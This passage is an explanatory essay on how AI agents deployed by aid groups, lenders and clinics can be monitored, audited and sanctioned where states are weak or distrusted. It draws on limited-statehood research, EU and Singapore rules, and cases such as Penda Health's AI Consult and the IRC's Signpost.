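# Overseeing AI agents where the state is weak or distrusted

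## Limited statehood, AI agents and what oversight normally assumes

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as databases, messages or payments. Public agencies, lenders, clinics and aid organisations can use agents to decide who gets money or treatment and then to deliver it. The best-known rules for overseeing agents come from places with working regulators and courts. Elsewhere, a government may be unable to enforce its rules, or many of its people may have good reason to avoid it. Political scientists call the first condition limited statehood and have studied in detail how health care, security and other services reach people who live with it. Most of their work predates AI agents, so applying it to them requires inference.

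### An agent and the people around it

The word "agent" has no settled legal meaning. The European Commission, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, notes that people apply it to different kinds of artefact, but broadly agree that an agent takes input from its environment and acts in ways that may affect it. Fintech News Singapore lists updating a database, processing a transaction and making a payment as typical actions.

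Suppose an aid organisation gives cash to displaced families in a district that government officials rarely visit. Families apply by text message. The organisation's AI agent reads each application, looks the household up in a registration database, writes back to ask for a missing birth date, decides whether the family meets the criteria, and instructs a mobile-money company to pay. No staff member approves individual payments. This example is invented because published accounts of agents working in such places are thin. Just Security's *Beyond the Battlefield* (2026), for instance, presents Diia, Ukraine's app for government services, as an example of "autonomous or agentic systems" in wartime. It describes how the app kept benefits and identity documents available under attack, but does not explain what any agent in it does. The same article discusses Colombia's Sisbén, which scores households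 by estimated poverty so that social programmes can select beneficiaries. Sisbén does not contact applicants or make payments, so it falls outside the definition of an agent, although many of the same worries apply to it.

Four parties matter in the cash example. The provider is the company that developed the agent and makes it available. The deployer is the aid organisation, which uses it on real cases. The funder is a foreign ministry that pays for the programme and may never see the software. The affected people are the families, including those whom the agent wrongly refuses and those who were never entered in the database. An aid organisation that commissioned its own agent would be both provider and deployer, because the legal definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page counts an organisation as a provider if it has an AI system developed and puts it into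 service under its own name.

Oversight covers monitoring, auditing and sanctioning. Monitoring means following what the agent does while it works, which requires current access to the system. For example, a staff member might look through each day's refusals and notice that one village has had no applications approved. An audit is a separate check, after the fact or at intervals, by someone who does not answer to the team running the agent. The auditor might compare three months of decisions with the programme's criteria and visit a sample of households to ask whether the money came. Sanctioning means imposing a consequence, such as switching the agent off, withholding the next grant, levying a fine or ordering compensation, and it requires power over somebody. Often no single body can do all three. The foreign ministry can stop the money but cannot see the refusals, while a village committee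 may know exactly which families went without but have no power to impose sanctions.

### What limited statehood means

*External Actors, State-Building, and Service Provision in Areas of Limited Statehood* (Krasner and Risse, 2014) defines areas of limited statehood as those parts of a country where central authorities cannot implement and enforce their decisions, lack a legitimate monopoly over the means of violence, or both. The definition deliberately leaves out what a state does with its power, so researchers have to establish separately, from evidence, whether a government provides clinics, schools or safety. *Limited Statehood Does Not Equal Civil War* (Risse and Stollenwerk, 2018) justifies this separation with the extreme case of Nazi Germany, which had a full monopoly of force but gave its Jewish and homosexual inhabitants no security.

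Statehood can be limited in part of a country's territory. Both pairs of scholars give the Amazon region of Brazil, north-eastern Kenya and parts of southern Italy as examples. It can also be limited in a single policy field, as with the environmental, schooling and social-security laws that many developing countries pass but never implement, or Greece's difficulty in collecting income tax. Statehood also varies in degree, from none at all to what the literature calls consolidated statehood. Risse and Stollenwerk point to Nigeria, where the state is very weak in northern Yobe and comparatively stronger in southern Ogun. A country's general reputation therefore tells anyone planning to oversee an AI agent little. A central bank might well be able to discipline a lender in the capital over its AI loan agent, even if the same country's welfare ministry could not send an inspector to the border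 districts.

Krasner and Risse reserve the narrower term "failed state" for states that have more or less lost the monopoly of force or the capacity to enforce decisions, and name Somalia, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Afghanistan. Most states are neither failed nor consolidated. Even a failed state usually keeps its international recognition, and with it the right to sign treaties. Somalia kept both for more than twenty-five years while its government had no meaningful control of the territory. A government could therefore sign an international agreement on AI with no prospect of applying it at home.

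Limited statehood is also different from civil war. Risse and Stollenwerk counted eighteen wars within states between 2001 and 2007, in twelve countries. All twelve had serious limits on statehood, but they made up only about a tenth of the cases of limited statehood in 2007. War does not cover whole countries either. In Chad, fighting reached almost 60 percent of the regions at its peak in 2007, and fewer than 15 percent in 2012 and 2013.

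Risse and Stollenwerk estimate that about 85 percent of countries displayed some degree of limited statehood in 2007. People often repeat the figure, but it shows less than it seems to. It rests on one indicator, the International Country Risk Guide's Bureaucracy Quality score, which runs from 1 to 4 and covered 139 countries. Risse and Stollenwerk averaged the ratings for January, June and December and counted every country that fell below 4, so a country with a competent but imperfect civil service counts the same as one whose ministries barely function. They left out the monopoly of force because measures of it are hard to separate from measures of civil war, and they wanted to compare the two. A national score for the civil service also cannot show the differences between regions and policy fields that are central to the definition of limited statehood. The figure does support the claim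 that fully consolidated states are rare. Krasner and Risse found a similar pattern with a world map built from three indicators: failure of state authority, the portion of the country affected by fighting, and the capacity to raise taxes. Neither study measures how many people live beyond the reach of a regulator.

Places with limited statehood usually still have some form of governance. In 2000 the carmaker Daimler set up an HIV/AIDS prevention and treatment programme in South Africa for its workers, their families and nearby communities. Krasner and Risse report that in the early 2000s an international vaccine partnership funded by the Gates Foundation immunised about half of Sierra Leone's children during the civil war. Companies, charities, customary leaders and foreign governments make rules and deliver services in such places, sometimes well, and some of them respond to incentives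 that can substitute for state enforcement. These organisations are likely to deploy AI agents and are also the likeliest candidates to oversee them.

### Weak capacity and weak legitimacy

An authority may be unable to oversee an AI agent because it lacks the means or because the people concerned do not accept the authority. Krasner and Risse call this acceptance empirical legitimacy and treat it as something particular audiences grant. National elites may accept an outside organisation that villagers reject, or the other way round.

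Risse and Stollenwerk write that trust within Somali communities in Somaliland and Puntland enabled them to act against HIV/AIDS and to accept foreign assistance as legitimate, although central state authorities were completely absent. Leaders whom a community trusts can get people to comply with burdensome decisions without a police force. Their authority extends roughly as far as the community itself. A trusted council of elders would be a good place to bring a complaint about the cash agent, and people would probably believe what it told them, but it could not make a software company on another continent hand over its records.

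The Philippine police under President Rodrigo Duterte had the opposite problem. Risse and Stollenwerk list the Philippines among the countries where the state, and the police in particular, used their capacities to oppress and violently discriminate against parts of the population, so added capacity made the targeted people less safe. If such a force ran the complaints office for a welfare agent, it might process the files promptly, but the people with the most to complain about would stay away. A survey of average trust in government would have missed this problem almost entirely, because Duterte was popular with a large part of the electorate. Oversight depends on whether the people the agent can hurt dare to deal with the authority that supervises it.

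Training, equipment and money may help an authority of the first kind. Given to the second kind, they could do harm.

### How current rules expect oversight to work

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission says its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover them. The Act's most demanding duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in employment, migration, law enforcement and access to essential services. An agent that decided on welfare payments or credit would probably fall under essential services.

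The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that deployers of high-risk AI systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to competent, trained people with real authority, and monitor how the system runs. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend use and tell the provider and the public authority that supervises the market. They must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months, tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and cooperate with the authorities.

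None of these deployer duties applies yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, published in July 2026, delayed the start for the high-risk uses listed in the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists what already applies: the prohibited practices (since February 2025), the rules for general-purpose models (since August 2025) and most of the transparency rules (since August 2026, when enforcement also began). A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual deepfakes followed on 2 December 2026. If the cash agent worked in Europe today, the law would forbid it to manipulate applicants or exploit their vulnerabilities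 in harmful ways, and the transparency rules would apply because it corresponds with people, but the duties to keep logs and assign trained overseers would still be a year away.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a framework specifically for AI agents on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) summarises it as guidance for organisations to assess and limit the risks beforehand, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and enable end users to act responsibly. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) adds that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Voluntary guidance of this sort depends on ordinary law. A company in Singapore has reason to follow it because someone could hold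 the company to account if its agent did damage.

The two approaches differ in legal force, but both assume that an identifiable organisation runs the agent and puts a responsible person in charge. They also assume that somebody will notice when things go wrong, and that a public authority or a court can then find out what happened and make the organisation pay.

### Six assumptions

Neither set of rules states the conditions under which that chain holds, but six can be inferred from what the rules would need in order to work.

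Overseers have to be able to find the deployers. The EU plans a mostly public database in which providers of high-risk systems must register. But according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, deployers have to register their use only if they are public bodies or act on behalf of one, so a private lender or an independent charity need not. According to the Commission's *Article 49* page, entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Even a complete European register would therefore leave out the aid organisation in the example, and in most areas of limited statehood an overseer could not count on having a register at all.

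The second assumption is that the overseer can obtain records. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", a qualification that could exempt deployers from much of this duty. The cash agent's logs may be on the provider's servers abroad, and the telephone company may hold the proof of payment. Organisations may also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Colombian officials limited what the public could learn about Sisbén's scoring because applicants had been misreporting their circumstances to qualify, a problem identified in a 2016 government policy paper. Just Security accepts this concern but objects that the resulting secrecy left design choices and eligibility thresholds with little independent oversight.

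Third, auditors must be independent and able to reach the site. For some high-risk products, the EU relies on accredited outside assessors called notified bodies. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that certain bodies accredited under other product laws may do this work for a transitional period while they await designation under the AI Act. If even the EU needs a stopgap, a district with no accredited assessors will find it harder to arrange independent audits. Distance and danger also make sites hard to reach. In Chad in 2007, an auditor would have had trouble visiting a fair sample of households in more than half the regions. An auditor who travels under the protection of the deployer or a local commander is also hardly independent of whoever provides it.

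Oversight also depends on people being able to complain when an agent harms them. The European Commission's *Recital 170* page states that anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the AI Act should be entitled to complain to the supervising authority. The EU's AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, has opened complaint forms for the systems in its charge. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, a complaint must name the country and describe the alleged infringement in detail. This would be hard for a displaced family that knows only that the money did not come. The family may not know that software made the decision, let alone which rule the software broke. Even a formal right of appeal can do little. In Colombia, households can contest their Sisbén classification, but they see so little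 of the criteria that they have trouble arguing with the result.

The fifth assumption is that penalties work. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and 15 million euros or 3 percent for most other breaches. Fines this large worry a company with sales and assets within the regulator's reach. A provider with no office in the country can ignore them, and a charity may have to pay them with money meant for the families. Penalties also need an authority to impose them. EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate theirs, and the Future of Privacy Forum found in the summer of 2026 that several still had not. Under Krasner and Risse's definition, which can apply to a single policy field, those states had limited statehood in AI regulation.

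The last assumption is that the overseer is not itself a danger, which rich-country rules have the least cause to examine. Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with the competent authorities, an obvious safeguard in a well-run state. But the cash agent's logs contain the names, telephone numbers and locations of people who have fled from someone. Just Security cites the Colombian scandal of 2009 to 2011, which revealed that the intelligence services had illegally monitored journalists, judges and opposition figures. If a similar agency were given full access in order to protect applicants, it would have a ready-made list of people to target. This assumption also conflicts with the others, because a fuller register and longer logs help predatory overseers as well as honest ones.

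### How far governments are from meeting them

The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI provides the broadest evidence on how far governments have got in governing AI. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports the results. The centre, a think tank based in South Africa, hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence on AI laws and policies, whether governments carry them out, and the work of civil society. The data cover November 2023 to September 2025. The average score was about 35 out of 100, with 55 for countries of the Global North, 27 for the Global South and 22 for Africa.

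Some of the component figures bear directly on the six assumptions. Only 18 percent of countries require the government to disclose the algorithmic systems it uses, which leaves even public deployers hard to find in most places. In the Global South, 78 percent of the recorded policy frameworks are non-binding, against 42 percent in the North, and non-binding rules cannot support penalties. The researchers found evidence of implementation for only 45 percent of the frameworks active in the South. Only 27 percent of countries have working arrangements for civil-society organisations to take part in AI governance. The centre found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of the 135 countries. Kenya and Ghana, two of only six African countries to score above the world average, are among the countries where it documented uses of AI that it classes as an unacceptable risk.

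The index covers AI in general, and its country scores are a poor guide to what a state can enforce. Singapore, whose administration few people would call weak, scored 45.21, below Nigeria at 45.93 and the Kyrgyz Republic at 51.64. The index measures commitments to human rights in AI and the steps taken to carry them out, so a capable state that has made few such commitments scores low. Nigeria's score is also national, so it is the same for an agent working in Ogun as for one in Yobe.

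## Finding the agents in use and who controls each part

Nigeria's national score does not show which AI systems are in use in Yobe. At least one, aprendIA, is in use there. It is a chatbot that coaches teachers through WhatsApp in Yobe and the neighbouring states of Borno and Adamawa. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, deploys it, working with the three states' education ministries. The IRC reports that aprendIA started with about 400 teachers, grew to 4,700 and should pass 22,000 before the end of 2026. Outsiders know this because the IRC chose to publish it. Anyone who wants to oversee AI agents in such a place has to start by listing the systems in use, then find out who can see, change or stop each one.

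### Making an inventory without a register

Procurement records are a good place to start because a contract names the supplier and may also specify where the data is stored and who can switch the system off. In *Managing the AI Future*, Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026) argues that for public institutions under stress, the purchase may be the last practical chance to demand safeguards. Aqrawi-Whitcomb recommends a data sheet on sources and known limitations, a log of decisions, a protocol naming who can pause or reverse them, and a plan for working when data or connections fail. An inventory should note which of these each contract includes. Published procurement reviews can add names to the inventory. For example, Access Now's *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* (2026) includes a case study of Signpost AI, the IRC's platform for building agents.

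Many systems, however, never go through a tender. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, had used its electronic records software since 2017 when it added an AI feature in 2024, so the original contract probably doesn't mention AI. Companies also give technology away. The IRC lists Google.org, Cisco and Anthropic among the supporters that provided seed capital or help in kind. Staff can also open a chatbot themselves. Alternatives Humanitaires' *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,539 people in 144 countries and territories, in which 93 percent had used AI tools but only 22 percent said their organisation had a formal AI policy. In a follow-up in January 2026, 95 percent used AI, and still fewer than a quarter reported a policy. People who answer a survey about AI are probably keener on it than their colleagues, but even half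 that rate would mean a lot of use that no contract records.

Donor reports and grant applications reveal projects that outsiders would otherwise hear about late. ICTworks' *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact* (2026) describes more than 30 initiatives whose organisers applied for grants from the UK Humanitarian Innovation Hub in early 2026. About 70 percent wanted to expand beyond a pilot. But applications describe plans, and grant paperwork can be vague about the technology. Humanitarian Grand Challenge's *CHIC AI Report* (2024), a funder's review of its own AI projects, found that some did not specify their methods. Donor files also would not cover a private lender that pays for its own AI loan agent.

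An overseer can also look for agents as an applicant would, by searching app stores and messaging services for the accounts of lenders, clinics and aid organisations and writing to them in local languages. This would find aprendIA quickly but would miss Penda's AI feature, because patients never see it, and any agent that sorts applications in a back office. A reply also looks the same whether software wrote it, a person wrote it, or a person approved the software's draft.

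Telecom companies know who rents text-message numbers, sends bulk payments and buys data. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) reports that Disha, a United Nations initiative with partners such as Google and McKinsey, uses AI on anonymised mobile-phone data to spot mass movements of people in disasters. A phone company that supplied the data could say who received it, but much less about how a customer reaches decisions. For example, it cannot tell whether a clerk or an agent compiled a batch of ten thousand payments. The company may also have good reasons not to discuss its customers.

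Interviews can reveal informal use that leaves no paperwork. In Sudan, community networks called Emergency Response Rooms coordinate aid through WhatsApp groups. Their volunteers have helped more than 11.5 million people since the war began in 2023, according to a second article in Alternatives Humanitaires (2026). A member of one network told an interviewer that they now use AI to get access to international resources, which a search of tenders would not have shown. But applicants may not know that software was involved, and employees who use a chatbot against the rules, or where no rules exist, have a reason to keep quiet.

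Because the sources have different gaps, each inventory entry should draw on at least two of them and give the date when someone last confirmed it. It should also record whether the system is used on real cases today, what it can do through other software, and whether a person approves each action. The inventory does not need applicants' names, and omitting them makes it less useful to anyone trying to find those people.

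### What organisations have documented

The IRC counts 20 projects in which it uses AI. Of these, the assistant for Signpost, its information service for people in crises, has the fullest published test results. In *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*, Annan (2026), who heads research and innovation at the IRC, describes a six-month test of the assistant in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. Moderators and protection officers scored each answer for safety, focus on the client and sensitivity to trauma. The pass rate rose from 52 to 77 percent, and staff reported working about 70 percent faster. Because almost one in four answers still failed, a person checked every reply, and the most sensitive questions never went to the model.

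The IRC then developed Signpost AI and has piloted what it calls agents in eight countries. In some places they deal directly with users, which suggests that a person no longer checks every reply there. In the published examples, the agents give information or guidance, and none changes a case file or sends money. On this evidence they only advise, and the word "agents" overstates what they do. Two other tools also seem only to advise: aprendIA, which has moved beyond its pilot stage, and ALMA, an early-stage assistant for refugees and other newcomers to the United States. Another project combines AI with satellite images to find children whom census records missed, so that health workers can vaccinate them. Annan wrote in October 2026 that the project's pilots in Somalia would launch in the next quarter.

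Outsiders also struggle to tell which company's model the IRC uses for a given project. An IRC press release thanks OpenAI for supporting its work on education in crises, which suggests that aprendIA may use an OpenAI model. But the IRC thanks Anthropic and Google.org elsewhere, and an organization that supports the work may not supply the model.

The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food-aid agency, has a project that people could easily mistake for a working autonomous system. WFP delivers food in Sudan, South Sudan and Uganda with Sherps, amphibious trucks that can cross swamps and flooded rivers, all with human drivers. After losing several drivers, it asked the German Aerospace Center (DLR) to develop a version that a person can steer from a safe place. Engineers have tested this prototype in Germany, and Geo News reports that a field trial in Uganda is planned for 2028. Dawn had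 earlier reported that WFP would test the trucks without drivers "early next year", so an inventory built on announcements could have listed driverless deliveries years too soon. Even in the remote version, a person will stay in control. The project's coordinator told AFP that no autonomous system could safely handle a crowd of desperately hungry people surrounding a truck.

WFP regularly uses AI elsewhere. *From space rovers to hunger maps* (Min, 2026) describes HungerMap Live, a public website that uses machine learning to track food insecurity in more than 95 countries. It informs decisions about where to send food but does not make them.

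Penda Health's AI feature, AI Consult, has the most evidence behind it. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship, provide much of Kenya's primary care. When a clinical officer at Penda fills in an important field of a patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software automatically sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a large language model made by OpenAI. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and yellow rings a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but AI Consult only advises, so the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

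The measured error rate of Penda's clinical decision support tool has depended heavily on who reviewed it. Clinicians had to press a button to use the first version. Penda's own quality team checked 100 random cases from the early months and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by trained physicians of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, or 7.8 percent, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. The model also made things up in 3.4 percent of cases, usually by misreading an abbreviation or a drug name. However, clinicians who used the tool removed a risk from their own first notes in 118 cases. If the true rate of harmful advice had been 7.8 percent during the first review, a random sample of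 100 would have contained none about three times in ten thousand. Either the tool changed between the two reviews or, more likely, the reviewers had different standards.

Penda introduced the automatic version in January 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Physicians who rated a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13 percent fewer treatment errors where clinicians had the tool. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

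The Gates Foundation funded a randomised trial of whether patients did better when their clinicians had AI Consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured the tool but was still compatible with no effect. The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 4.2 percent of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The earlier figure of 7.8 percent covered visits of every kind, so the lower figure here does not show that the tool became safer.

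As their deployers describe them, none of these systems decides who is entitled to something or moves money. Korom and colleagues mention that future versions could include agents that carry out actions in medical records after a clinician confirms them. Organisations may well be doing more than they publish, given how many staff use AI without a policy. But an overseer who relied on announcements of "agents" would end up with a long list of prototypes and systems that only give advice, and might still miss an agent that was turning families away.

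### Who controls which part

Several organisations usually share control of one deployment. AI Consult is a useful example because the trial report names them. OpenAI owns the model and sells access to it over the internet. A software company supplies EasyClinic, the cloud-based records system, and built its connection to the model. Penda controls the written instructions that define a red, yellow or green case. Penda can also see the most, since its clinical managers can look at the inputs, colours and final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day. OpenAI's model receives the clinical details without names, contact details or identity numbers.

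Penda can rewrite the instructions at any time, and it could also change model supplier because the design works with any general-purpose model. The on-off switch is in EasyClinic, the records system. During the trial, a configuration error there gave AI Consult to some clinicians who should not have had it, until the team noticed and corrected it. An overseer who wanted to be sure the tool was off would have to check EasyClinic's settings as well as ask Penda.

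Even the deployer may not see everything that happens. Early in the 2025 rollout, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts about the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because they did not always appear on screen and the software did not yet record acknowledgements.

The Kenyan state's main role was to authorise research. Nairobi County and the national science commission authorised both studies, and the Ministry of Health approved the first. But the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that AI Consult fell outside its scope. Approving a study of a tool does not amount to supervising its everyday use, so even a working state can have almost no oversight of a deployment on its territory.

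In WFP's project the communication links matter more. DLR's *AHEAD* describes a global control centre that plans routes from satellite and drone images, and a local centre in a container at the site, where the remote driver sits. Mobile networks, satellites and broadband connect the two centres and the truck, and the local centre also has a direct radio link. If a commander ordered the phone company to shut its masts, the driver would lose one connection but keep others, whereas most chatbots and payment agents have no such backup.

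The servers that host an agent may be far from the people it affects. In March 2026, according to Aqrawi-Whitcomb, Iranian drones struck Amazon's cloud facilities in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and Amazon advised customers to move their work out of its Middle East region. An agent hosted there could have failed for people in a country that was not attacked.

### Hosted and open-weight models

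GPT-4o is a hosted model, meaning that OpenAI runs it and customers send it requests. The company that runs a hosted model can usually see how customers use it, within the limits of the contract. It can also alter the model, retire it or close an account. It can do all of this even when the model is used in districts that no inspector can visit, but it may know nothing about those districts and owes their residents no explanation.

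With an open-weight model, the deployer downloads the files and runs them on its own or rented computers. The developer then cannot see the requests, change the model or withdraw it. Whoever owns the computers gains some of that control. A cloud company can switch off a machine it rents out. An aid agency that keeps a server in its local office can go on working when the international connection fails, but soldiers can seize the server.

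Auditors have a reason to prefer open-weight models, because they can keep a copy of the exact model and rerun old cases on it. With a hosted model, they depend on the provider to keep the old version available. Agweyu and colleagues tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and warn that their results are specific to that version. Hosted models are often cheaper, however. In the trial, GPT-4o cost about four US cents per patient, and a small clinic or aid office would probably struggle to buy and maintain its own machine at that price. Choosing between open and hosted models also doesn't change who controls the rest of the deployment. For example, a payment company can block a transfer whichever model approved it.

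### A hypothetical example in three districts

In the invented cash agent example, an aid agency pays $60 a month to each of 40,000 households, or $2.4 million in all. District A, which the government holds, has 20,000 of these households and receives $1.2 million. District B, which an armed group holds, and district C, which both sides contest, each have 10,000 households and receive $600,000. Each month the agent rechecks eligibility and queues the approved payments. A finance officer in the capital checks only the total, then releases the payments as one batch.

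The agency uses a hosted model. One government-licensed mobile-money company makes all the payments. In B, the company's masts and the shops where people collect their cash operate with the armed group's permission. In C, the front line moves and the network often fails.

| Layer | Who fills it | What they can see | What they can change | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A provider abroad | The text of requests, within the contract's limits | The model version and the terms of use | Eligibility checks in all three districts |
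| Hosting | A cloud company in a third country | Traffic, and stored files if the agency has not encrypted them | Where and on what terms it stores data | The agent in all three districts |
| Messaging channel | A text-message firm | Phone numbers, times and messages | Which messages go through | Applications and replies |
| Telecom and payment | The mobile-money company | Recipients, amounts and withdrawals, but no refusals | Fees, limits and identity checks | Payments to one household, one district or everyone |
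| Deployer | The aid agency | Everything the agent records | Criteria, instructions, approval steps and choice of model | The whole programme |
| Funder | A foreign ministry | The agency's reports, and whatever the grant allows it to inspect | Conditions of the grant | Future instalments |
| Local partner | One local organisation in each district | Who applied and who went without | Registration details | Registration in its district |
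| Territorial authority | The government in A, the armed group in B, neither side reliably in C | What it observes, or makes others hand over | Permits and local rules | Access, shops and masts where it has control |

The front line does not determine who controls each layer. The government has no officials in B, but it licenses the mobile-money company and could order it to freeze the accounts of all 10,000 households there. The armed group has no control over the model or the database, but it can close the shops. The agent would then keep approving payments that nobody could collect, and the provider would notice nothing unusual. In C, neither side can guarantee that the programme will run, because the other can interrupt it.

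If the agency switched to an open-weight model, the provider would lose its powers over the agent, and the programme could continue even if a foreign company closed the agency's account. But the agency would have to detect misuse by itself. If someone copied the agent along with the database and used it to pick out families for another purpose, no provider would be monitoring the requests.

An outsider trying to find this agent would find pieces of it. The agency's purchase records would include a cloud contract and a model account. The ministry's annual report might mention only digital cash assistance. Families could provide the number they text, and the mobile-money company could confirm a monthly batch of 40,000 payments. All of this would be equally consistent with clerks choosing the households, so someone would still have to ask the agency's staff who or what decides which households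 get the money.

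## Who has reason to oversee when the state cannot compel

The agency's staff could decline to answer. Where a regulator is effective, they would probably talk, because the regulator could get a court order. In district B nobody could make that threat, so an overseer would need another way to put pressure on the agency, such as influence over its grant, its reputation or its access to the district. Political scientists have studied such substitutes mainly in car factories, mines and oilfields.

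### The shadow of hierarchy

Companies often regulate themselves because they expect a government to do it more harshly if they don't. Political scientists call this threat the shadow of hierarchy. Suppose a capable central bank tells lenders to agree on a standard for AI loan agents within a year, or it will write one. The lenders would rather draft the rule themselves, so they negotiate. The threat also gives them a reason to keep the agreement afterwards. Börzel (2012), in *How Much Statehood Does it Take*, points out that business associations can rarely punish members who cheat. Without a state behind the agreement, each lender would be tempted to leave compliance to the others.

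Börzel (2010), in *Governance with/out Government*, reasons that a government able to impose its own rules has little need to bargain with companies. A very weak government needs their help but may refuse it because it fears that richer, better-informed companies will take control of its policy. Cooperation should therefore be most likely when the state is strong enough to threaten companies into cooperating but too weak to do everything itself.

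This leads to a paradox in areas of limited statehood. The weaker the state, the more people depend on private organisations to make rules and provide services, and the weaker those organisations' usual incentive to do so. Yet some companies do it anyway. *Governance without a state* (Börzel and Risse, 2010) explains that other pressures can replace the missing threat of state compulsion. The literature describes four of these "functional equivalents": fear of having no order at all, pressure from outside states, market reputation and community pressure.

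Börzel adds that companies are more willing to reduce the harm their own business does than to pay for a public service, because reducing harm usually costs much less. An aid agency that reviews its own agent's refusals is limiting harm, whereas an office that checked every agent in the district would be a public service that someone had to fund. These incentives are therefore more likely to lead organisations to oversee their own agents than to lead anyone to oversee all of them.

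### Fear of having no order at all

A company may step in because it needs something that nobody else will provide. South African carmakers did this during the HIV epidemic. *Does it Really Take the State?* (Börzel, Hönke and Thauer, 2012) cites estimates that 15 to 20 percent of sexually active adults had the virus. The carmakers had spent heavily on training their workers and stood to lose that investment to illness and absence, while the state was neither able nor willing to deal with the epidemic. They set up treatment programmes for employees and then worked with local clinics and schools. *Multinational Corporations and Service Provision in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Hönke and Thauer, 2014) reports that the company's medical services at Daimler's Mercedes-Benz plant in East London reached more than 30,000 people, including employees' families.

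Mining companies faced the same epidemic, but their workers were mostly low-skilled and so cheaper to replace, and the companies at first excluded those who were infected. Börzel and colleagues credit trade unions, public pressure and new labour law with changing this. The post-apartheid government banned compulsory HIV tests and automatic dismissal, which made it more expensive to ignore the disease. Fear of disorder was enough only for companies with something costly to lose, and the mining companies acted partly because the state could change the law.

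The mobile-money company in the cash example would lose deposits and customers if people came to believe that AI agents were draining their accounts. It therefore has good reason to look for agents that send duplicate or fraudulent payments. But a family that receives nothing does not show up as a problem in the company's records.

The aid agency also has more to fear from wrongful payments than from wrongful refusals. If money went to people who did not qualify, the foreign ministry might suspend the grant, and the whole programme would stop. If the agent wrongly turned away a family, the agency would lose nothing and might never find out. With only this incentive, the agency would probably build good checks against fraud and poor ones against wrongful refusal. Similarly, Börzel describes the HIV programmes as limited to employees and their families until wider social pressure extended them.

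The model provider has almost nothing at stake. If each eligibility check cost four cents, the cost per patient in the Nairobi clinic trial, the provider would receive $400 a month from all the households in district B. That is too little for any company to send an investigator to a war zone.

### Pressure from outside states

A foreign government can sometimes threaten force or penalties when the local one cannot. Most directly, outside powers have governed territories themselves, as in Bosnia and Afghanistan. Börzel also describes how international law may hold companies and charities to the standards of the state whose tasks they take over, and how a home state can regulate what its organisations do abroad. Home-state law is the most likely of these to affect an AI agent, since it needs no troops and applies to organisations that already have an office and a bank account the home state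 can reach.

The prospect of a law can influence companies even if nobody has passed it. In 1999 nine of the world's largest mining companies formed the Global Mining Initiative, which led to an industry body whose members must report on sustainability in a common format. Börzel and colleagues trace this to campaigns against the industry and to the prospect of tougher rules in Britain, Canada, the European Union and the United States. Reporting does not by itself make mines cleaner, but the companies would hardly have agreed to it if they had thought those governments powerless.

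Model providers look exposed to pressure from foreign governments. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer note in *Global AI Governance—Part 2* that the companies building the most advanced systems are headquartered mainly in the United States, China, France and very few other countries. A handful of governments could therefore put pressure on nearly all of them. An international aid agency is exposed in two ways, because a foreign state may both regulate and fund it. A local lender that borrows, lends and keeps its assets in one country has little to fear from the EU or California.

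### Whether today's AI laws reach a refusal abroad

Suppose the cash agent misreads a birth date and refuses an eligible family in district B. Whether European law applies depends first on where the aid agency is based. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers deployers established or located in the Union, and that clause sets no condition on where the affected people live. Read literally, it covers a charity in Brussels even if all 40,000 households are on another continent. If the same charity were based in Geneva or Nairobi, the Act would cover it as a deployer only if the agent's output were used in the Union. A payment decision in district B would not normally meet that condition.

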